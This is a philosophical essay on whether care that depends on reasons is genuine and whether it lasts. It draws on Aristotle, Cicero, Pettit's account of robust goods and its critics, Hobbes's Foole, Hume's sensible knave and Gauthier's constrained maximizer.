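# Caring for reasons: whether concern for others that depends on reasons is real and whether it lasts

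## What the claim says and where it comes from

Writers on friendship, love and morality have long asked whether someone who cares about others only for a reason really cares about them, and whether anyone can count on that care to last. For example, a neighbour might visit a sick man every week, bringing the newspaper and putting out the bins, but stop when he learns that the man has changed his will to leave the house to a niece.

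Most people who hear this story conclude that the neighbour never cared about the sick man and that his attention was never going to last. These are separate claims. Under the constitutive claim, attention that depends on a reason does not count as care, however warm it looks. The stability claim is a prediction that such conduct will end when the reason does.

The constitutive claim and the stability claim could each be true without the other. Suppose the sick man never changes his will, and the neighbour, who wants only the house, visits every week for eleven years until the man dies. If the constitutive claim is right, the neighbour never cared about him, yet his visits lasted as long as anybody's could. Now suppose a different visitor loves the sick man because he is the funniest person on the street, and would lend him money without expecting it back. The illness sours him, he stops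 being funny, and within a year she has lost her affection for him. Her care ended with its reason, as the stability claim predicts, but it would be odd to say that she did not care about him while it lasted.

People do infer one claim from the other ("he stopped, so he never cared"), but the inference assumes that real care does not end. It also depends on why he stopped. Perhaps the neighbour had taken the bequest as a sign of friendship and felt hurt and insulted by the new will. Someone who wanted only the house would be disappointed, but he would hardly be hurt in that way.

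### Caring as an end and caring as a means

Final care is concern for another's good for that person's own sake, while instrumental care is attention to another's good because it serves some further aim of the agent. This distinction is usually made precise in terms of desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, a desire and a belief can together produce or sustain another desire. Someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best place for one is the bar on Main Street comes to want to go there. The desire to go to the bar is instrumental. Some desires must be ultimate, meaning that the person does not hold them for the sake of satisfying another desire, because otherwise the chain would run in a circle or go back for ever. The neighbour's desire to visit is instrumental, since he wants a house and believes that visiting will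 keep him in the will. Without that belief, nothing would sustain his desire to visit.

In most real cases, motives are more mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the example of a driver who slows down where children are playing, partly because she cares about them and partly because she does not want a conviction for reckless driving. Her caution is altruistic as well as self-interested. The neighbour may likewise have been fond of the sick man and also wanted the house, and he may have needed both motives to visit in bad weather. If so, his fondness alone was too weak to keep him visiting, but it was still final care. The end of the visits therefore does not by itself show that he had none.

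Care is reason-dependent if it would stop once the agent ceased to have, or to believe they had, a certain reason. All instrumental care is reason-dependent, because it rests on a belief that it serves a further aim. The constitutive claim needs something like the converse, that reason-dependent care is never final, which does not follow. Gabriele Taylor's 1976 definition of love, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005), shows how care could be both reason-dependent and final. On her definition, a lover wants to benefit the beloved because he believes that the beloved has certain characteristics, and he regards the satisfaction of that want "as an end and not as a means towards some other end". The belief explains why he has the want, but it is not the want's aim. Taylor may be wrong about love, but the combination is not contradictory, and a defender of the constitutive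 claim has to explain why it falls short of care.

### Reasons that justify and reasons that move

Philosophers use the word "reason" for two things. A normative reason counts in favour of doing something, while a motivating reason is one that somebody acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. But if the Chancellor is corrupt, her motivating reason may be that the tax will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which is not a reason for her, as Chancellor, to introduce it.

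When the will changes, the sick man is still ill and lonely, so everything that favoured visiting him still does. The neighbour has lost only the consideration that moved him. "He cares only when he has a reason to" is therefore ambiguous. If "reason" means a normative reason, the sentence fits someone who would keep visiting for as long as the man was ill and lonely, which is hardly a criticism. If it means a motivating reason, the sentence fits the neighbour, but it also fits many people whom nobody would criticise, and the interesting question is which reasons they act on.

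The agent's beliefs also matter. The neighbour would stop if a gossip told him, wrongly, that the will had changed, and he would carry on if it had changed and nobody told him. The definition of reason-dependent care therefore mentions both having a reason and believing that one has one.

### How care starts, what sustains it and what would end it

How someone came to care is a poor guide to why they care now. Suppose a woman was extraordinarily kind to a boy, and he helps her years later when she is in difficulty. Their past explains why he helps her rather than some stranger in need. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism points out, he may still be acting for her sake if he is not using her as a means to his own good or merely returning a favor.

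In work from 2019 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under empirical approaches, Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz trace the origins further back, to the mechanisms that produce desires. Some people may want others to do well because having such desires has brought them rewards in the past. Piccinini and Schulz count this as altruism, but call it "non-classical" because learning from reward evolved to serve the learner's own fitness. Their use of the term is broader than the definition of final care above, since it includes desires for another's good that a person derives from a desire for their own good.

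The neighbour may have visited for the house in the first year, but by the third because he liked the old man. If the will changed at that point, he would grumble but still come. The Encyclopedia describes ultimate desires as ones that practical reasoning neither produced nor sustains. Read strictly, this definition would exclude his desire, because reasoning about the house produced it. It seems better to ask why he visits now.

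Care may depend on a fact that is not its purpose. Suppose the neighbour would never speak to the sick man again if he found out that the man had once beaten his children. The thought has never crossed the neighbour's mind, and he does not visit in order to spend time with someone who has not beaten his children. This is a background condition: the agent does not think about it while caring, but its failure would end the care. Most affection probably has a few such conditions. Much of the constitutive claim's appeal comes from confusing them with the purpose of the care.

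### What care can depend on

The debate mostly concerns three kinds of reasons for caring, and each makes care depend on something different. When the reason is the agent's own advantage, care depends on circumstances such as the contents of a will, which may change even if neither person does. When the reason is something about the other person, such as their wit, character or need, care depends on whether the person stays that way. When the reason is duty, care depends on the agent's moral convictions and on whether the duty still applies. A woman who visits a sick man because she promised his late wife will come whether he is charming or foul, and whoever inherits his house, but she may stop if she decides that she has kept her promise.

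Philosophers call the sick man's need an object-given reason for concern, because it is a fact about the man, who is the object of the concern. An inheritance available only to people who truly cared would be a state-given reason, because it is a benefit of being concerned.

Duty is a hard case for the view that only personal advantage spoils care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who returns a borrowed book on time because he promised to is acting from a moral motive but not an altruistic one, while someone who gives a friend a book because the friend will enjoy it is acting altruistically. The woman who visits the sick man only to keep her promise seems more like the borrower. She has nothing to gain, but it is unclear whether she cares about him.

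According to another tradition, which the same entry associates with David Hume, Adam Smith and Arthur Schopenhauer, people in favourable conditions respond emotionally to how others fare, and they neither look for reasons to do so nor should. On this view, looking for a reason is already a sign that something has gone wrong.

### What "stable" can mean

Care is robust if the agent would still give it were present circumstances different, and persistent if it continues as circumstances change over time. A neighbour who visits only in the hope of an inheritance may keep visiting for eleven years because the will never changes, but that care is not robust. Care can also be robust without persisting. A nineteen-year-old may be sincerely ready to stand by a friend through poverty, disgrace or prison, yet lose touch by thirty because his own character has changed. The philosopher Philip Pettit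 has built an analysis of love on robustness, while everyday complaints about fair-weather friends tend to mix the two properties.

Care can also persist or end when the agent reflects on his own motives. The neighbour may believe that he visits out of affection, then ask himself why he really comes and realise that he wants the house. He might be ashamed and stop, carry on anyway, or find that he would like to be the kind of visitor he thought he was. This test differs from robustness against outside events because nothing in the sick man's circumstances has changed.

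More stability is not obviously better. In a 1996 discussion quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on love, Delaney noted that people want two things that are hard to have together: a lover who would go on loving them if they became a schmuck, and one who "would never love a schmuck".

Harry Frankfurt's view of caring, from the same entry, brings the constitutive and stability claims closer together. Frankfurt thought that caring about something has less to do with feelings or opinions than with "more or less stable motivational structures" that shape a person's preferences and limit their conduct. If he is right, some stability is part of what caring is, so attention that came and went from week to week would not be care. But "more or less stable" is much weaker than "permanent", and the visitor who loved the sick man for his jokes could easily meet that standard.

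### Aristotle on useful friends

In Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people find usefulness, pleasure and goodness lovable in one another, and he describes a kind of friendship based on each. His version of the constitutive claim is that friends of utility do not love each other for themselves but for some good that they get from each other. His version of the stability claim is that such a friendship dissolves once the reason for it has gone. It is coincidental, because it does not rest on who the friend is, and the useful, in W. D. Ross's translation, "is not permanent but is always changing". Aristotle thinks these friendships are most common among the old, who sometimes do not even enjoy each other's company, while the young seek pleasure and fall in and out of love within a single day. Only good people who love each other for their character have complete friendship,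 which lasts as long as they are good, and he holds that goodness endures.

"As long as they are good" is a condition, so even complete friendship depends on a reason, the friend's goodness. Aristotle therefore cannot mean that all care that depends on reasons is unreal. He means that a person loves a friend for himself when the love depends on the friend's character, and not when it depends on what the friend happens to supply. Complete friends are useful and pleasant to each other as well as good, but their friendship does not exist for the sake of the usefulness. Aristotle even allows that useful friends wish each other well in the respect in which they love each other. A shopkeeper, for example, might wish a supplier good health and a full warehouse without thinking about the supplier's marriage. In the following chapter, Aristotle acknowledges that people do call such associates friends.

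The argument assumes, as a matter of fact, that usefulness is short-lived and goodness is not. Aristotle's own example counts against this. He mentions that people class the friendship of host and guest among the useful ones, but Greek families passed that bond down from father to son. In the *Iliad*, Diomedes and Glaucus refuse to fight each other because the grandfather of one had entertained the grandfather of the other. Aristotle also assumes, in this passage, that a friendship keeps the reason it began with. This leaves out the neighbour who came for a house and stayed out of liking, although a little later Aristotle allows that lovers may remain friends once familiarity has led them to love each other's characters.

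### Cicero on advantage as cement

Cicero's *De Amicitia* (44 BC, translated by William Falconer in 1923) is a dialogue in which Gaius Laelius talks about his dead friend Scipio Africanus. Laelius rejects the view that friendship comes from weakness and that people make friends to get what they lack. If that were so, he argues, the people with the least would be best suited to friendship, but the most self-reliant people stand out for seeking and keeping friends. He says that he and Scipio did not need each other, and that although their friendship brought great advantages, it did not begin in the hope of them. He also argues that if advantage held friendships together, removing the advantage would end them, "but since nature is unchangeable, therefore real friendships are eternal".

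The part about cement is hard to dispute, though it leaves open how often the advantage disappears. The part about nature is much weaker. Laelius has argued that friendship begins in nature, and he then treats nature as what holds it together, as though a natural beginning guaranteed a lasting bond. But hunger is natural too, and it passes once we eat. People may always make friends because it is in their nature, even if each particular friendship ends.

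Cicero knew that friendships end. *De Amicitia* goes on to list what breaks them up, including rivalry in courtship, money, competition for office and requests to do something wrong. Later Cicero has Laelius give advice on how to end a friendship decently when tastes or politics have changed, and mention that Scipio himself had broken with a friend. Laelius says that he is speaking there of ordinary friendships and not those of the wise. This protects the claim that real friendships are eternal. But if a friendship's ending shows that it was never real, no broken friendship could count against the claim, which is then true by definition and no longer a prediction.

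Elsewhere in *De Amicitia*, Laelius gives a better argument for caring about the difference, one that does not depend on how long anything lasts. He says that a friend's love delights us much more than any material gain we get through him, and that people who base friendship on expediency leave this out. The sick man whose neighbour came faithfully for eleven years to get the house would have lacked that love.

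### From advantage to reasons in general

Aristotle and Cicero both criticized friendship based on advantage, but neither objected to loving a friend for his virtue, which is how Laelius says he came to love Scipio. The broader suspicion of any care that has a reason owes more to the Christian idea of agape, the love that God has for people and that people are to have for each other. The theologian Anders Nygren, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on love, described God's love as "spontaneous and unmotivated", meaning that it does not respond to any merit in the people God loves. He contrasted it with eros, which he thought acquisitive and egocentric, and which later writers have described as love that responds to the beloved's merits and so depends on reasons. Someone who judges all care by agape will see much less difference than Aristotle would have between the woman who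 loved the sick man for his jokes and the man who wanted his house.

Edyvane (2003), in *Against unconditional love*, rejects that measure, at least for romance. He observes that in other parts of life people think a commitment is better when they can make sense of it by giving reasons, and he argues that the best kind of romantic commitment is also conditional.

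## Whether caring must hold up in circumstances that never arise

Even people who agree with Edyvane that love can have conditions usually hope it would survive a lost job or a serious illness. Philip Pettit thinks this hope concerns what love is, not just how long it lasts. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), he argues that love requires more than looking after someone as things actually are. A person who loves someone would also look after them in other circumstances, even extremely unlikely ones that never arise.

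If he is right, there is some reason to accept the constitutive claim that the neighbour was not a friend, even if the will never changed, because he would have stopped visiting if it had.

### From open doors to love

The idea came out of Pettit's work on political freedom. *A Question for Tomorrow* (Pettit 2012) borrows Isaiah Berlin's picture of options as doors. If someone wants to go through door X and finds it open, but doors Y and Z were locked, she gets what she wants but did not have a free choice among the three, even though she never tried the other two. It also would not be enough for each door to be open in proportion to her chance of choosing it. On Pettit's own conception of freedom, the doors must also not stay open merely because a powerful doorkeeper is in a good mood.

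Pettit finds the same structure in love. In Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Gwendolen believes that her fiancé's name is Ernest and says that she could not love a man with any other name. This dismays him, because his name is actually Jack. Her affection is as warm as he could wish, but he thinks that she does not truly love him if her affection depends on the name. Pettit points out that this is funny because it is obvious to the audience but not to her.

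Pettit calls love a "rich" good and pairs it with a "thin" one, which he calls care. He likewise pairs honesty with truth-telling, and respect with restraint from interfering in other people's choices. To give someone the rich good, a person has to provide the thin one robustly, meaning in the actual circumstances and in a range of other possible ones. "Care" here refers to conduct, specifically responding to someone's needs and wishes with the partiality that people expect of a lover. It is much less than final care. The neighbour who brings the newspaper and puts out the bins provides it, whatever he hopes to get in return.

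### Which circumstances count

Nobody would look after another person in every possible circumstance, and Pettit does not require that. He limits which circumstances count by setting three conditions, which he calls priming, support and modesty.

Priming means that the reasons of love are still in place, mostly because the other person still needs something. A woman who brings soup to a friend with flu is still his friend even if she would not have brought it had he been well. Support means that nothing overrides those reasons. She can stay at home if she has a medical emergency of her own, or if she could deliver the soup only by leaving a stranger to die. Modesty means that she is still capable of acting on the reasons. If the road is under snow, or she is so depressed that she cannot respond to anyone, her failure does not count against her. Pettit explains this condition in terms of blame,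 since accepted standards either excuse her or exempt her altogether.

To apply the test to the neighbour, we suppose that only the will has changed. The sick man is still lonely, no emergency has come up, and the neighbour is as fit as ever. All three conditions hold, but the neighbour stays at home, so he fails the test, however unlikely the change to the will was.

The visitor's present disposition makes it true that he would have come anyway, so the sick man's friendships don't depend on events in imaginary worlds. Hurley, in his review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, illustrates this with two people who both tell the truth, one because it suits him today and the other out of honesty. On Pettit's view, they perform the same act but different actions, because the disposition behind an action is part of what the action is.

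### A friend who is 99% reliable

It is not obvious why anyone should worry about very unlikely circumstances. People deciding whether to insure a bicycle consider how likely theft is. Pettit thinks that people who value love or friendship do not discount improbable failures in this way, and he sets out to explain why.

Suppose a woman who cannot drive will need a hundred lifts over the next few years, and she has two friends with cars. Each time she asks Dan, he thinks about the petrol, what else he could do with the evening and what she might do for him in return. He decides to help 99 times out of 100. Ruth does not think about any of this, and is willing to drive her unless she has something more urgent to do. But Ruth's car is old and her health is poor, so she manages only 95 lifts, which makes Dan the better friend if we judge by the number of lifts.

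Counting journeys may overstate how much Dan helps. He will probably refuse when helping is hardest for him, and that could be the night the woman needs to get to hospital. If that drive is worth fifty ordinary lifts, the hundred journeys are worth 149 in all. Dan provides 99 of that, while Ruth can be expected to provide 95% of it, or about 142. This is a good reason to prefer Ruth, but it concerns only how much help she is likely to give. Pettit's claim would apply even if the lift Dan refuses were no more important than the others. Dan would then be ahead by 99 to 95, and Pettit would say that Ruth still gives the woman something that he does not.

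Pettit explains the difference by where the danger comes from. People want to make natural dangers less likely, which is why they get vaccinated. If a danger comes from another person's will, they also want not to be at that person's mercy, however kindly that person is likely to treat them. That is why people are glad of the law's protection even if all their neighbours wish them well. Ruth's failures are due to her car and her health. Dan chose to fail the one time he did, and even on the 99 occasions when he turned up, it was up to him whether his passenger got her lift. As Hurley summarises Pettit's point, someone can become less likely to harm another person while keeping full control over whether to do so.

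Ruth too could refuse, but according to Pettit, as long as she thinks as a friend, she does not treat staying in for her own convenience as an option. Game theorists have used a model called the envelope game to study the value of a partner who helps without first checking how much trouble it will be. Pettit adds that other people disapprove of those who let their friends down, which makes friendship a little more secure. This seems true, but a friend who turned up only for fear of what people would say would again be weighing her own interests.

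### Whether people want protection or love

Ferguson (2018), in *The Value of Robustness*, doubts that dispositions like Ruth's protect anyone very much, and denies that people value them for protection. Ruth can stop being the woman's friend, so the woman is still vulnerable to her. People often do not want the love of someone whose feelings they cannot return, even though it would make that person less likely to hurt them. And most people who fall in love become more vulnerable than before, and are glad of it. Ferguson thinks that robustness matters because it makes good things more likely, and that here the good things are acts of love and friendship, not mere favours. On this view Ruth can still rank above Dan, because she performs 95 acts of friendship and he performs none.

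Pettit agrees that people fall in love for other reasons and that it usually makes them more vulnerable. He replies that he was asking a different question, which is why people who already depend on someone do not discount the improbable ways that person might fail them. Similarly, he says, it is good that people keep the promises they have made to us, but it does not follow that it was good that they made them. He adds that a disposition can make someone more secure without making them completely secure. Pettit thinks Ferguson's own proposal is close to his, because the way to perform more acts of love is to act out of love on each occasion, and to do that is to provide care robustly.

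Pettit does not think love can substitute for law. In his version of Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Torvald has no wish to control his wife Nora, but the law allows him to. She reads the books and sees the friends she likes, but only because he lets her, and that remains true however robust his devotion is.

Comparing Dan and Ruth doesn't easily settle this dispute, because they differ in two ways. Dan reserves the decision for himself, but he also seems to think less of the woman than Ruth does, and she might mind that more. Hurley describes a case that separates the two differences. Someone has conditioned a stranger, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to always do the woman favours, perhaps more reliably than any of her friends would. She needn't fear that he will choose otherwise, and she might well be glad of the lifts, but she has not gained a friend. I find the case convincing on the limited point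 that friendship is more than a guarantee of favours.

Sven Nyholm makes a related objection. He argues that people value being loved in itself, not just for the protection or reliable care that comes with it. They also want their partners to love them freely, and it is unflattering to think that a partner looks after them only because a disposition overrides the partner's will. Pettit answers that he never meant love to be a tool that happens to produce secure care. Having antibodies is what being immune consists in, not a separate cause of immunity, and he thinks acting out of love is related to providing robust care in the same way. He also does not accept that a good disposition takes away someone's freedom, since it works by making them sensitive to certain standards. But he agrees with Nyholm that love is much more than a disposition to provide care. If so, a person could pass Pettit's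 test without loving anyone, as the conditioned stranger does.

### Which reasons disqualify

Robust care depends on reasons. Ruth would stop driving the woman around if the woman learned to drive, and nobody would conclude that Ruth had never cared about her. Defenders of the constitutive claim therefore have to say which reasons disqualify care, since they cannot object to all of them.

They might start by pointing out that when the woman learns to drive, only the lifts stop, and Ruth is still ready to help if the woman breaks her leg, whereas the neighbour is no longer ready to help once the will changes. But this cannot be the whole answer, because friends of Aristotle's best kind would also lose their readiness to help if one of them became wicked, and the visitor who loved the sick man for his jokes lost that readiness too.

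Ferguson argues elsewhere that Pettit's conditions set the wrong limits. Modesty excludes circumstances in which the person has lost the disposition to care. Suppose a man would lose his disposition to care for his wife if she got a bad haircut. Modesty then excludes the circumstances with the haircut, so he counts as loving her if he would look after her in all the others. By the same reasoning, Gwendolen counts as loving Jack, and a gold-digger counts as loving his rich wife if he would lose his disposition to look after her once her fortune was gone. Ferguson concludes that robust care is not sufficient for love.

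He also notices that the test oddly favors the more fickle husband. The man would fail if the haircut left his disposition intact but stopped him from acting on it, yet he would pass, and so count as loving his wife, if it destroyed the disposition completely.

Pettit has a good answer about the gold-digger. He says that people keep a disposition even when they lose the opportunity to exercise it, so a gold-digger whose wife goes bankrupt is still disposed to sponge on her. If that was his disposition all along, the bankruptcy stays within the range, and he fails. The same goes for the neighbour. But Gwendolen and the man with the haircut are not trying to gain anything, so this answer does not work for them. For those cases, Pettit could appeal to the accepted standards for excusing people, since hardly anyone would accept a haircut as an excuse.

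Ferguson replies to this sort of move that the standards alone would then determine the answer, and robustness would add nothing. That seems too strong, because someone still has to ask whether the husband would fail in the circumstances that the standards pick out. But Ferguson is right about the more important point, which is that measuring how robust the care is can't explain why wit is a respectable reason for loving someone and a haircut is not. That takes a separate view about which reasons are good.

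Ferguson also denies that love requires robust care. A man can love a woman who never needs anything from him. Pettit would say that the man is ready to give her love but has not yet given it, but that describes acts of love better than being in love. Ferguson therefore defines the two separately. An act of love is an act of care done for the reasons proper to love. Being in love means being disposed to perform such acts in a suitable proportion of the circumstances that call for them, and what counts as suitable varies with context and culture. If the husband sits up all night with his wife because she is ill and frightened, although he would not have done so after the haircut, he has performed an act of love on Ferguson's view, even if most people would hesitate to say that he is in love with her.

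This account is more useful for judging reason-dependent care, because it allows care to be real on a particular night even if it would not have held up in other circumstances. On this view, what the husband would have done in those circumstances is often good evidence of his motives, but it is not the same as his motives.

### Moral limits on love

A friend may sometimes withhold care for moral reasons, and care that depends on being morally permissible can still be real. Dorothea Gädeke argues that respect is more basic than love and limits what love can demand. For example, a lover does not have to become a slave or sacrifice a stranger. Pettit welcomes this suggestion, though they differ over whether respect is a right that limits the pursuit of good outcomes or is itself one of the goods. Pettit would allow disrespectful treatment if nothing else could save life on earth. But both would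 agree that Ruth can refuse to drive the getaway car and still be a friend.

Pettit is himself a consequentialist, so he holds that whether an action is right ultimately depends on how good its outcomes are. This threatens to make every friendship conditional on its doing enough good. He answers that people should mostly act out of love, honesty and respect, and consult the general principle only when something suggests that they are about to go wrong. He compares them to a cowboy who lets the cattle find their own way and steps in only when one of them strays. The principle is then a background condition, similar to the one in Peter Railton's earlier example of a loving husband's devotion.

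Hurley objects that a friend who would suspend the friendship whenever she could do more good elsewhere does not have the disposition that Pettit values. She would be like Dan, except that she would be calculating on behalf of the world. How serious this is depends on how often the principle requires her to suspend the friendship. Her friends have little to complain about if this happens only when lives are at stake, but a great deal if it happens whenever she could make slightly better use of her evening. Andrić (2019), in *Consequentialism and Robust Goods*, rejects the theory as a whole because he thinks it implies very implausible judgements of value. But his target is the theory's consequentialism, which someone could give up while keeping Pettit's description of love.

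### Robust now and gone next year

Pettit's analysis does not guarantee that love will last. He says himself that a disposition that makes someone secure at one time "may not be very stable". Whether Ruth's care is robust this Tuesday depends on what she would have done that day if the woman had been poorer, or duller, or had lived further away. It does not depend on what Ruth would do if she had stopped being a friend, because modesty excludes those circumstances from the range. So someone could know exactly how she would behave across the whole range without knowing whether she will still be a friend next year.

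The neighbour's visits were the reverse, since they lasted without being robust. Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, gives the similar case of a friend who cares about someone only because of their enormous wealth. If they are very unlikely to lose it, his care is secure in Herington's sense of the word, which is simply the probability of continuing to enjoy something given how the world is now. (Pettit means protection from another person's will.)

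Herington also argues that a risk does not make a person's life worse if they never know about it and it never materialises. One of his characters, Bao, has a heart defect that could kill her in any year, but the laboratory has mixed up her results and told her she is healthy. She dies ten years later in a car accident. Herington thinks her life was no worse than that of a woman with a healthy heart who lived and died the same way. If he is right, the mere risk that the neighbour would stop coming did the sick man no harm, since he never knew about it and the neighbour never stopped. But the sick man may still have missed out on friendship, which Herington accepts could be part of a good life and could require robust care.

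All this limits how much Pettit can reassure someone worried about the future. A loving partner will not usually reconsider the relationship because of a bad mood or an attractive colleague, and that is worth having. But the partner may still fall out of love. A woman deciding whether to give up her job and move abroad to be with someone needs to know how likely that is, and she cannot learn this from Pettit's account of love.

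### What an analysis of love can tell us about people

Pettit assumes that love, virtue and respect are central to a good life, and his book is mainly about the structure they share. This kind of analysis can correct bad inferences, such as judging whether someone's care was real by how long it lasted.

It cannot show how many people are like Ruth. Pettit makes several claims about how people behave, such as that friendship stops them from calculating and that other people's disapproval helps keep them loyal. These could be false of many people even if he is entirely right about what friendship is. People also can't settle the matter by asking themselves what they would do, since Dan may sincerely but wrongly believe that he would never refuse a lift. The best evidence comes from cases in which the reason for helping actually goes away, but each case covers only one of the many circumstances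 in Pettit's range.

Often the circumstances that would test someone's caring never arise. At the end of Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Jack discovers that his parents named him Ernest after all, so nobody ever finds out whether Gwendolen would have married a man called Jack.

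## Caring because it pays

Gwendolen gains nothing by insisting on the name Ernest. People who worry about conditional care usually have a more ordinary condition in mind, that the carer must benefit. Being good to others often does benefit us, so someone who wants only his own advantage may behave well for years. The problem arises when being good wouldn't benefit him. Suppose the sick man gives his neighbour £500 in cash to post to a niece who isn't expecting it, and has forgotten about it by the evening. Nobody would find out if the neighbour kept the money. If he has been good to the man only for his own advantage, it is hard to see why he should post it.

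### The Foole and the sensible knave

In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* in *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that people must keep their agreements because otherwise they remain in a state of war. He then imagines a fool (the "Foole", in the original spelling) who accepts that people make agreements and that breaking them may be called injustice. The Foole asks whether breaking one might sometimes be reasonable, since everybody has to look after himself. He thinks the case for breaking an agreement is strongest when what he gains would put him beyond the power of anyone he has wronged.

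Hobbes answers that a reckless act does not become reasonable because it happens to turn out well. Nobody can survive without allies, and a man who breaks his agreements shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him. They will accept him as an ally, or keep him as one, only if they misjudge him, and he cannot reasonably count on that.

The weak point in Hobbes's reply to the Foole is the word "declares", because a man who breaks an agreement in secret declares nothing. In *The Invisible Foole*, Vanderschraaf (2009) gives Hobbes a harder opponent by combining the Foole with the shepherd in Plato's *Republic* who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd kills the king and takes his throne, but Vanderschraaf points out that he could have robbed people one at a time without anyone learning who had the ring, so nobody would have known whom to punish. Vanderschraaf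 reads Hobbes's reply as an argument about repeated dealings, and finds it inconclusive because it depends on what people know about each other. He offers two other replies to the Invisible Foole. The power to hide may not last, and after enough unexplained wrongs people may stop keeping agreements with anyone, which would hurt the Foole too.

Neither reply gives the neighbour much reason not to steal the £500. The neighbour needs to hide only one theft, and it is too small to stop the whole street from trusting each other. The threat of exclusion also fails when the victim is too weak to exclude anyone, a case Hume considered.

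Even if Hobbes had succeeded completely, the result would have fallen short of care. He distinguishes a just man from one who avoids injustice out of fear, whose will, he says, is framed by "the apparent benefit of what he is to do". In the same chapter he says that nobody gives without intending some good to himself. So he could accept the constitutive claim and conclude that people can live together in peace without much care in that sense.

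David Hume, in the *Conclusion* of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), gives the argument to a "sensible knave", who agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, so he follows the rule and takes advantage of the exceptions. Hume admits that it will be difficult to find an answer that convinces someone who thinks this reasoning needs one. But he points out that knaves who intend to cheat in moderation risk being tempted to go too far and permanently losing their reputation. He thinks that even a knave who is never found out has given up a good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

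The warning about temptation is plausible, but it is another general rule with exceptions. The rest of Hume's answer persuades only people who would mind being knaves. If keeping the £500 would make the neighbour lie awake, he has a reason to post it, but only because he already cares about something besides money.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

David Gauthier tried to do without that assumption. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argues that a person with purely selfish aims has reason to become someone who keeps agreements even when breaking them would be advantageous.

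Hume's example of two farmers, which Vanderschraaf also uses, shows what such a person stands to gain. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Each would do better if they brought in both harvests together. But once the first farmer's corn is in, he gains nothing by returning the help. The second farmer foresees this and doesn't help him, so both lose their corn. Gauthier calls people who always take the best available option straightforward maximizers. A constrained maximizer returns the help if she is dealing with another constrained maximizer.

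Straightforward maximizers would do better than constrained maximizers if nobody could tell them apart, but would find no partners if everybody could. Gauthier thinks that people are in between, or "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions with better than chance accuracy. Whether honesty pays then depends on how accurate those judgements are, how common each kind of person is, and what each outcome is worth. Suppose that a cheat gets £3 and the victim nothing, two people who cooperate get £2 each, and two who make no deal get £1 each. Half the population are constrained maximizers, who recognise each other 80% of the time and are fooled by the straightforward maximizers they meet 20% of the time. A constrained maximizer can then expect £1.30 from an average meeting and a straightforward maximizer £1.20. If straightforward maximizers succeed in cheating 30% of the time,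 the figures change to £1.25 and £1.30, and honesty no longer pays.

With these payoffs, constrained maximizers do better than cheats only if the rate at which they recognise each other, divided by the rate at which cheats fool them, is greater than (1 + *r*)/*r*, where *r* is the constrained maximizers' share of the population. The ratio has to exceed 3 when they make up half the population, and 11 when they make up a tenth. So by Gauthier's argument, it is rational to be dishonest among people who are mostly dishonest, or who are good at hiding it.

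Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, raises a deeper objection to Gauthier's view that if it is in someone's interests to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other perfectly. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it would be rational to refuse the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this, but later said that nobody need stick to a disposition that he knows has made his life go worse. Parfit then adds that the disposition had once saved the man's life. It has therefore done him more good than harm, so on the revised view it would still be rational to keep the coconut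 and die.

Parfit concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. Trustworthiness helps the farmer while she is making the agreement. Once her corn is harvested, it may do nothing except lose her a day's work. If she could stop being trustworthy overnight, a selfish theory would imply that she should.

What happens on that second day depends on what the disposition is, and MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, finds that Gauthier leaves this unclear. It might be a mechanism, such as a hypnotic compulsion, that makes the farmer help regardless of what she now prefers. In that case she has arranged to be forced, and she would escape if she could. Or it might be a change in what she wants, so that she now prefers helping a fellow cooperator to having the day free. MacIntosh thinks this second reading makes better sense of Gauthier's theory as a whole,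 but he notes that nothing then constrains her, since she is doing what she most wants to do.

A farmer with the mechanism is like the conditioned stranger who does favours without being a friend. The farmer who has changed what she wants is more interesting, because she acquired her new desire for the sake of advantage but no longer holds it for that reason. But she wants to deal fairly with people who will deal fairly with her, and she may still have no interest in how the other farmer's life goes.

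### Admiring a demon

Hume thought that kindness is in a person's own interest too. He argues that a man who could design his own character, and had to pick one desire to build his happiness on, would choose benevolence. It is pleasant to feel and to look back on, and other people envy a man's success in making money but wish a generous man well. Hume adds that most people are already convinced of this and would like to be generous, but fail to be "because they do not feel themselves such".

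That gap, between having a reason to want an attitude and having a reason for the attitude, is known as the wrong kind of reason problem. In *The Strike of the Demon* (2004), Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss a demon who will inflict severe pain on people unless they admire him. The case makes trouble for philosophers who think that to be valuable is to be something there are reasons to favour. The threat looks like an excellent reason to admire the demon, but nobody would say that it makes him admirable. Many philosophers reply that it is only a reason to *want* to admire him, and to bring that about if one can. Others call it a reason to admire him, but of the wrong kind to show anything good about him.

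Beliefs work the same way. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. The reward makes the belief worth having without making it more likely to be true.

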